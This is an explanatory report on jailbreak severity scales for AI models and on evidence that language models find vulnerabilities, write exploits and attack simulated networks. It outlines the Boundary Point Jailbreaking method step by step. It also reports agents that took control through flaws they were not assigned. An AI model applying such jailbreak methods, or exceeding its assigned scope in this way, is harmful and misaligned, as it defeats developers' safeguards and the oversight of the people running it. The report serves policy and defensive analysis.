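- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "None" or "Informational", through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4, Critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials, rated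 CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Anthropic's reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This provision is sensible and partly makes up for the problem with averages, since a narrow jailbreak that finds a flaw as serious as Log4Shell could do more damage than a broad one that finds only minor flaws.

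In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak's severity level depends on the date, even though the model does essentially the same thing in all three cases. A jailbreak that finds the flaw is rated more severe in the two cases set in December 2021 than in the third, set today, where it is CJS-0 because other tools can now do the same.

The axes match the formula fairly well. Capability gain corresponds to s₁ − s₀, while ease of weaponization and discoverability determine b. Anthropic adds scores where the formula multiplies, but it describes its levels as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. Nobody has data to check whether the scores on each axis really behave like logarithms.

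The scale's main advance is its comparison with other tools. An older formula, in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, combines how many vendors and models a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how faithful the answers are. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so a technique that got every model to produce a beginner's tutorial could score very high.

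Outside critics have found two gaps in the new scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. The US government no longer bases its patching deadlines on CVSS because the score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected system. The same jailbreak technique has very different consequences when used on a customer-service chatbot than on a model that controls a company's servers. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft also holds that severity depends more on the consequences than on the technique. The critics are right about cases where an attacker turns a company's own AI agent against it. Their objection is weaker for the threat that Fable 5 raised, because a hacker using a jailbroken model as a tool brings their own setup and targets.

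The other gap is the software around the model. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a small program and had a tiny model look for them inside a pipeline of conventional tools, which they had refined on the same nine flaws. The pipeline found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none of them and pointed to the right line of code for only two. They call this a case study, and a frontier model would contribute far more. But it shows that a measurement of what a model can do may largely reflect the software around it, so a fair measurement of capability gain has to give the same software to the jailbroken model and the models it is compared with. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's draft does require an equivalent setup before it scores a jailbreak at zero.

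### Is a small jailbreak a warning of a larger one?

A government could accept that a jailbreak was harmless and still worry about it. If Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards with a simple request, someone more determined might get much further.

A small jailbreak is strong evidence of poor safeguards only if it is much more likely to turn up in a badly protected model than in a well protected one. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in any model, and if that is right, finding one is weak evidence that a model is badly protected. The effort testers need is more informative, but the evidence on this for Fable 5 is mixed. FAR.AI's search failed against it, though FAR.AI published four weeks after the model came back and so probably tested the improved safeguards. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Fable 5's documentation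 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. Anthropic still said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably judged this one to be narrower.

Experts have also become better at finding jailbreaks. An attacker normally can't tell how close a refused prompt came to working on a closed model. CNAS describes how the Institute overcame this in February 2026 with a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker randomly distorts a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then adjusts the attack text added to the prompts to raise the score, reduces the distortion, and repeats until the undistorted prompts get through. In April the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six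 hours.

Riegler and colleagues, who are sceptical of restricting single models, concede that a developer's tests measure only what its own staff managed to get out of the model, and that someone with better tools or more computing power may get more. They call this the best case for restricting access. It is a good reason for a short restriction while experts try to extend a new jailbreak, but it becomes weaker the longer capable people try and fail.

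Not every jailbreak can justify restricting a model, because then no developer could release anything. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists but doesn't establish whether finding one costs $58 or $58 million, and the harm formula depends on that cost.

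A strict regulator could reply that if one failure would be intolerable, nobody should release the model. That position is consistent, but it is an argument about what the model can do. If it is correct, the government should have kept Fable 5 off the market on June 9, before anyone had jailbroken it.

### The moving baseline

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models could do the same. Each new release makes this defence easier, because developers can then compare the next model with a more capable one.

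Comparing each model only with the previous one could let harm build up, as the invented figures show. Suppose nine models are released one after another, and each raises attackers' chance of success by three percentage points, taking it from 3% to 30%. Restricting any one of them while the previous one is still available prevents only $3 million of harm. If each restriction costs $5 million, none is worth imposing, yet the nine releases together do $27 million of harm.

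The baseline can change quickly. Anthropic later tested how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could write exploits for Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has been calling for regulation, so it had reasons to publicise this result. If the result holds up, a jailbreak that exposed Mythos's exploit-writing ability would have given attackers a large gain in June but only a small one by the autumn, even with no change to Fable 5.

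The comparison is still right for a decision about one model, because withdrawing it prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally capable one for free. A moving baseline also partly reflects progress in defence, since today's advanced capabilities may become routine defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. But the slow patching of Log4Shell shows that this takes time.

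A government could limit the problem by comparing a model only with tools that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic's list of models that could find Amazon's vulnerabilities included its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but a government could have restricted those too. Kimi K2.7 is a better comparison because its parameters are already public. If it matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples, that alone was enough to make Anthropic's point about those examples. A government could also measure the total gain since a fixed date alongside the gain over current tools, which would show when many small gains had added up to a large one. It could use that total to decide when to stop arguing about individual models and spend its money on patching.

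### Who does the grading?

Anthropic uses the draft scale to grade flaws in its own product, rating the jailbreaks that researchers send to its HackerOne programme, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). The rule against lowering a level gives only partial protection, because it applies after someone has chosen the four scores. Capability gain matters most of the four, and the developer has an obvious interest in scoring it at zero. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor at most, but describes the company as trying to write rules for its whole industry.

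Resilient Cyber would rather have the scale run by an independent standards group such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so he isn't neutral about who should do the work. The Frontier Model Forum has published a version for several developers to share, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It rates jailbreaks from zero to three and, like Anthropic's draft, uses capability gain to limit the overall rating. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with it. It is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then. A shared scale makes it harder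 for one company to adjust the rules in its own favour, but the Forum's members are the developers whose models would be graded.

CNAS wants the government to assess reported jailbreaks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, try variants and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge how universal it is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is and how many people can reproduce it. They would also judge its depth, meaning whether it works only for a single question or throughout a long task by an agent. Anthropic's four axes don't score depth separately. The response would range from a patch, through identity checks, to cutting off public access.

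This would have answered several of the open questions about Amazon's jailbreak, but the government isn't a neutral grader either, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Fable 5. Outsiders could check any grader's work only if the grader published the number of attempts, the success rates and the models used for comparison, with the dangerous details removed.

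## How well do language models find and exploit software vulnerabilities?

How much an attacker can gain from jailbreaking a model depends on how well the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities. By November 2026, the best models were finding serious flaws in some of the world's most thoroughly tested software and writing working exploits for hundreds of them. Most of the large figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models, but the maintainers of Firefox and Linux have confirmed enough of the findings that the ability isn't in serious doubt. It is less clear how much of this work requires the newest models.

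### How a model searches for a flaw

The method is simpler than one might expect. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic used it. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, let the model work there as an agent, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The search went roughly like this:

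1. Choose where to look. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Each copy of the model then starts on a different file, so that hundreds of copies don't all find the same flaw.
2. Read the code and form a suspicion, for example that nobody checks the length of a piece of text before copying it.
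3. Test the suspicion by running the program on an input that should trigger the flaw. If nothing happens, the model revises its idea or drops it.
4. Discard false alarms. A fresh copy of the model gets the finished report and has to say whether the flaw is real.
5. Judge the consequences. The fresh copy also sets aside flaws that are real but trivial, and human experts check the most severe ones before Anthropic tells the maintainers.

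Anthropic's best-known find was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report which parts of a transmission have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing parts. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Mythos Preview found that the code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, an omission that is normally harmless. It then found a second mistake. If a single message made OpenBSD delete the only gap on the list and add a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new entry to the deleted one, and the machine would crash.

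Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that it tested as both below one point and above a higher one. This is possible only because computers store such numbers in a limited space, where they wrap round like a car's odometer. The mistakes are each easy to overlook and dangerous only in combination, which probably helps explain why nobody reported the flaw for 27 years.

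The most serious flaw Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in a thousand runs lets a stranger crash the machine but not take it over. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Before language models, the main automated way of finding such flaws was fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer is fast and needs no understanding of the code, but it is unlikely to stumble on an input that has to meet several unusual conditions at once. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed for years. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame, and it used one very high number to mean "no slice here". A frame with enough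 slices would eventually reach that number and confuse the program. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so neither fuzzers nor human reviewers caught the mistake in 16 years. A model that reads the code can notice that two parts of it disagree about how large a number may get, and then build a file to suit. (Anthropic thinks this particular flaw would be hard to exploit.)

Most of Anthropic's examples are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. One reason is that these flaws are easy to confirm. A standard tool called Address Sanitizer catches such errors while the program runs, so it exposes a model's false alarms automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla reports of 112 Firefox flaws found by its earlier model Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

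Log4Shell was a different kind of flaw. The lookup feature worked as its author intended, so no memory error would have revealed the problem. A model might still have spotted it by reading the code, but a search that relied on crashes for confirmation would have dismissed it. There is less public evidence about how well models find flaws like this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model, reports that the model found one on an up-to-date mobile device, where an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

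### From a crash to a working exploit

An attacker who can crash a program often has much more to do before controlling it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in between. The attacker might start with the ability to overwrite a few bytes, and has to use it to gain the ability to read and write memory at will, and then to run code. This requires knowing where things are in memory at that moment. Modern systems deliberately make such attacks hard by loading programs at random addresses and confining risky code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can access.

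The kernel, the core of an operating system, is even harder to exploit. Other programs constantly rearrange its memory, and some flaws can be exploited only if two events happen in the right order. A failed attempt often crashes the whole machine and leaves few clues about what went wrong.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploiting a vulnerability into 16 steps, grouped into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's input only reaches the faulty code. The model must then trigger the flaw, gain control of some memory inside the sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally run code of its choice. The tests used V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually controlled memory inside the sandbox within about 60 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, and needed between 110 and 200 turns to finish.

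An experiment by Saebo and colleagues also shows that success at writing exploits depends heavily on the proof of concept a model starts from. They gave two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. Proofs of concept that already gave strong control over the program helped a lot, raising MiMo's successes from 11 of 24 tasks to 18. On nine tasks where the proof of concept showed only that the faulty code could be reached, neither model produced an exploit. Nine tasks is a small sample, and some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit. Still, a count of crashes is a poor guide to how many exploits will follow.

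### From SQLite to Mythos Preview

In November 2024 Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers, before the faulty version reached users. Saebo and colleagues point out that the Big Sleep team rated its agent no better than a fuzzer built for the particular target.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. The systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, and also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

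In 2025, models working on their own still found vulnerabilities inconsistently. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model, which had no tools and could not run anything. But o3 found a different kernel flaw, one Heelan already knew about, in only 8 of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

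Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) reports that agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 different exploits for one zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, of which GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took under an hour, and a typical Opus run cost about $30.

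Exploits suit this kind of search because a computer can check whether they work. Heelan's QuickJS could not normally open a network connection, so a connection meant the exploit had worked. An agent can therefore try thousands of ideas without a human looking at any of them. Heelan concluded that a group's ability to write exploits would soon depend on how much computing it could pay for rather than how many hackers it employed. He also cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than its counterparts in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the defences. He asked the AI companies to spend a very large budget attacking the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the results even if they found nothing.

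Three months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. As of April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them, and Anthropic kept the rest secret, so outsiders couldn't check them.

Hired security experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the model's other ratings are as accurate, Anthropic has over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. This estimate is shaky because Anthropic sends its reviewers the findings that look most severe, and the model may be less accurate about the others. For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its report. Once Anthropic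 releases the report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the text existed in April, but not that the flaw is as serious as Anthropic says.

The bigger change was in exploitation. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, Mozilla had already fixed them, and 181 counts successful attempts, some of them against the same flaw. The exploits also worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without all the defences of a complete browser. The number became famous without this context, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) wrongly describes it as 181 usable attacks made from flaws that Mythos had found. The difference between the two models is still striking because both faced the same task.

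Anthropic's broader test better measures how often Mythos Preview succeeded without being given a promising flaw. The company ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of the program ten times, or in about one of every 700 runs, while Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic's example of a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system is more disputed. The blog flyingpenguin argues that an earlier Claude model found the flaw and that Mythos Preview got the credit. FreeBSD's security notice of March 26 thanks Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" but doesn't name the model. It could have been either one, because Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month when it published its results on April 7. If the blog is right, the example exaggerates the improvement from the earlier model to Mythos, but a language model still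 helped to find an old and serious flaw.

### GPT-6 Cyber on Linux and Firefox

The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber found a serious memory flaw in V8, which Google patched in July. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to a small group of vetted customers. By then, OpenAI's researchers had done much of what Heelan asked for, with the Linux kernel as the target.

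They ran the test in mid-October. One group of agents identified the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents searched that code, tried to trigger each suspected flaw on a test machine, and wrote exploits for the most promising ones. Press reports range from 61 flaws to thousands because they count different things. The figures below all come from OpenAI, as reported by Help Net Security in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and by The Indian Express.

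| What OpenAI counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents triggered on a test machine | 1,724 |
| Exploits that gave an ordinary user full control | 1,169 |
| Different flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with a proposed patch | 304 |
| Flaws among the 948 fixed in the main Linux code after ten days | 61 |

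TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, is therefore misleading. The model proposed patches, but the Linux maintainers decide whether to accept them. OpenAI may have contributed little even to the 61 fixes, since other people had already reported many of the same flaws.

All 948 exploits require the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine, so they help with gaining privileges but not with entry. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the target as a development version of the kernel. If so, some of the flaws may have been too new to have reached most computers.

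In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had taken control through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 are still alarming because the agents had found another way in, but including them would have made the count of exploitable flaws wrong. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check. TechRadar reports that only about 3% of the findings the agents couldn't reproduce came from a mistake in the model's analysis, so some of the rest were probably real flaws that are hard to trigger.

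On the same system, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Sol is a general-purpose model, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for security, so the difference isn't all due to general progress.

OpenAI puts the cost of the run at $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploit. Dividing the total by the 588 new flaws gives about $2,060 per flaw. The total covers API credits, which are what OpenAI charges for use of the model, but not the salaries of the people who built the system or reviewed every exploit and patch. Because it includes failed attempts, $1,279 is an average over a large search. An attacker who needs only one exploit could stop at the first success and spend far less than $1.2 million, but might well spend more than $1,279.

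OpenAI also values its 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, by multiplying their number by the prizes that hacking contests have paid for one, but nobody would buy that many at that price. A smaller test is more informative. OpenAI ran its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened Linux kernel for which Google pays rewards. In 112 hours, and for $32,936, they produced 21 zero-day exploits, or about $1,570 each. Google had accepted 26 such exploits from everyone in the world in 2026. OpenAI's 21 had not been through Google's checks, but if most of them would pass, a few days of computing nearly matched the year's accepted total on a target that attracts experts.

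The Firefox findings have better outside confirmation. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate how unsafe its browser is. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of them by the time of the launch, according to Hardwareluxx. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* quotes Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, calling GPT-6 Cyber a "world-class model for cyberdefense", though such praise is normal at a product launch. More usefully, he said that Mozilla had already hardened Firefox using several generations of frontier models, and this one still found serious flaws that they had missed. Software may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with a better model than the one used to test it.

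### What the benchmarks measure

Announcements like these are hard to compare because each company chooses its own targets and budget. Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, and the three main ones in this area all use real flaws that were already known.

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507, in 188 software projects | The code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program |
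| ExploitBench | 41, all in V8 | The code, a description and the patch | Steps up the 16-step ladder, ending with running code of the model's choice |
| ExploitGym | 898, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code without permission, by means of the given flaw |

All three give the model the rough location of the flaw, so none of them measures how well it can search a large program for a previously unknown one. The model may also have seen the answers to old flaws in training, which Carlini and colleagues give as a reason for testing on zero-days instead.

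Top scores on the CyberGym benchmark are close to the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June 2026, up from 81.8% for a preview version, according to CyberMaterial. Lee and Brumley criticise CyberGym for counting a crash as a success, because this leaves out the hard part of exploitation.

ExploitBench's own results support the criticism. Every model gets three attempts at each flaw, with the browser engine's normal defences switched on. Almost all of the models reached the faulty lines easily, because the patch shows where those lines are. MiniMax M2.7, a cheap public model, reached them on 40 of the 41 flaws but triggered only 6, and never gained control over memory. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5, the best public model at the time, did so on one, and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. A benchmark that counted only reaching the flaw would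 have given MiniMax and Mythos Preview nearly equal scores.

That was in May. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi. It isn't clear whether this means the model exploited every flaw to run code or did something less demanding. If it ran code in every case, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

ExploitGym is larger and covers more kinds of software. In the first tests, the agents had two hours per flaw, and the researchers switched off standard defences such as random memory addresses. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. The defences stopped most of the exploits, cutting Mythos Preview's total to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

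The agents often broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been given, as OpenAI's agents later did in Linux. Mythos Preview took control in 226 tasks, but 69 of these didn't count because it had used a different flaw. GPT-5.5 took control in 210 tasks, and 90 of these didn't count for the same reason. The official scores therefore understate how often the models took control, though part of the difference may come from known flaws in old versions of the software.

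An AI judge decides whether an exploit used the right flaw. For most models two different judges had to agree, but only Anthropic's Claude Code judged the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a comparison with human experts on 58 runs, Claude Code made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview's score of 157 may therefore be slightly too high. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper with academics, but the academics designed the benchmark and the methods.

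OpenAI's latest ExploitGym scores are 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber's score is more than triple GPT-5.5's result from May, which was 120 of 898, or about 13%. But the two results may not be comparable, because OpenAI ran the new tests itself and the score depends heavily on the conditions. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per flaw instead of two, it kept solving more tasks, with no sign of levelling off. Comparing OpenAI's two models with each other is safer, provided it tested them in the same way. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

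### Can small models do the same?

After the Mythos announcement, sceptics claimed that small, cheap models could find the same famous flaws if shown the relevant piece of code. If this is true of flaws in general, restricting a frontier model achieves much less.

The claim is plausible but limited. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, three open-weight models succeeded at between 62% and 68% of the requests classed as safe, which included finding flaws in files the researchers had selected. But finding the right code to examine is a large part of the work. The OpenBSD flaw was in public code for 27 years, and nobody knew to look there. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can show the model only the relevant function and word the question in a way that hints at a problem.

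A model's usefulness for finding vulnerabilities also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 5% of the time. If a tester shows it only the flawed function, the model looks excellent. On the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms and probably finds the real flaw, and someone has to check every alert. A model that can run the program and test whether the suspected flaws are real does most of that checking itself. A fair test would therefore also show each model plenty of sound code, including the repaired version of the flawed function, and count the false alarms.

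The sceptics are right that these results don't come from the model alone. Anthropic's method first ranks the files, and OpenAI's agents first discarded 93% of the kernel. Conventional software could do part of this filtering, and a small model is cheap enough to run on every function of a program. But the tiny model described earlier depended on a pipeline that its makers had tuned to the planted flaws, and nobody has shown that such a pipeline works as well on a large program with unknown flaws.

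OpenAI's Linux run is better evidence about how much the model matters, because the surrounding system stayed the same. GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than five times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol. But both are frontier models, and the figures count exploits, which are harder to write than flaws are to find. It may well be that small models with good supporting systems find many of the flaws that frontier models find, but that few small models can write the exploits. The ExploitBench results support this possibility.

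### What maintainers and exploit writers report

A false vulnerability report takes almost no effort to write, but the maintainer has to read it and try to reproduce the problem. Linux maintainers received many worthless AI-written reports for a time, but this changed in early 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, maintainers confirmed a shift to legitimate reports, while the number reaching the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. The summary also lists five kernel flaws found with Claude that maintainers have confirmed and patched. Maintainers have the most reason to complain about false alarms, so their change of mind is strong evidence that the reports have improved.

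Anthropic and OpenAI both have human experts check their models' findings before maintainers see them, so the low rate of false reports from these companies partly reflects this filtering. A careless user of the same model could still send maintainers many worthless reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces its programme for open-source projects, says that many maintainers already have to sort through more reports with the same limited time.

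Writing exploits also still took professional skill. *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (STAR Labs, July 2026) describes how a researcher wrote a Linux exploit for the TyphoonPwn hacking contest. AI helped to find the flaw, trigger it and improve the timing, but it had "clear blind spots", and the researcher's judgement remained crucial for the fine-tuning. Three months later, OpenAI's agents were writing hundreds of Linux exploits. Either the models improved quickly or OpenAI's system supplied much of the guidance that the researcher had given by hand, and probably both.

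On November 8, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sounded relaxed about the large number of vulnerability reports. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes him on a kernel release that contained "various AI fixes". He wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

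## Can a language model carry out a complete attack on a network?

A working exploit is one part of an intrusion. Researchers test whether a model can do the rest alone by letting it attack a cyber range, which is a simulated network. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range in every run they completed, without human help. But nobody was monitoring that network for intruders, and there is much less evidence about how models perform against monitored networks.

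### Many steps on a live target

Heelan, whose agents wrote the QuickJS exploits, explains why success at writing exploits may not carry over to intrusions. A model writing an exploit can practise on its own copy of the program and crash it thousands of times without the victim noticing. Getting into a network, moving between its machines, staying there and copying data out all require some searching on the victim's own systems. One wrong action can get the attacker noticed and thrown out, which ends the search, so more computing power helps less.

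Heelan suggests looking for clues in site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's online services running. Like attackers, these engineers work on live systems where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be irreversible. If companies start selling agents that do this job unsupervised, the same models could probably find their way around a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the work.

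The number of steps is a difficulty in itself. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the model succeeds at each step with probability p. If it can't repair a mistake, then:

chance of completing the attack = p³²

A model that gets 95% of steps right completes the attack about 19% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 72% of the time, so a fairly small improvement in per-step reliability nearly quadruples its success rate.

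Repairing mistakes helps even more. If the 95% model detects each failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99.75% and it completes the attack about 92% of the time. On a live target, however, each extra try is another chance to get caught. If every action has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then throws the attacker out, an attacker who needs 32 actions stays unnoticed about 19% of the time, and one who needs 64 actions about 4%.

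Real attacks are less rigid than this because a network usually has several routes to the same goal. The attacker also may not need a high success rate. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob could attack 100 similar ones with a 19% chance of success each and expect to get into 19, but a spy who wants one particular company's files needs much better odds.

### The Last Ones, a weakly defended network

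The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test a whole attack, from reconnaissance to control of the network. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to TechInformed, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker must take the steps largely in order. The attacker begins by exploring the network and breaking into a web application, then steals passwords and moves to other machines. Later steps include reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and tampering with the system that builds the company's software. The last step is to copy data out of the network. The Institute left a vulnerable route through the network for the models to find.

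In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, published figures for a simulated company network that was probably this one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public models at the time completed more than half of the attack, and that a full attempt cost about £65. That is cheap for 20 hours of expert work, but none of the models finished. Their performance fell sharply in reverse engineering, for which they had little training data, and when they had to manage several processes at once.

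Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview's results were still improving near that limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

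The compounding formula gives a rough idea of where Mythos Preview failed. Three successes in ten attempts correspond to a reliability of about 96.3% per step. A model that was equally reliable at every step would complete about 18 steps on average before its first fatal mistake. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that it usually got through the early steps and failed later. This fits TechInformed's description of the later steps as needing longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

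*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. Results on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, are better evidence of progress. The earlier Mythos Preview failed to complete it, while the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

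Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over the Institute's simulated company network. "Consistently" may slightly overstate their success rate, since Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July assessment in which the strongest closed models completed a 32-step range in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so once.

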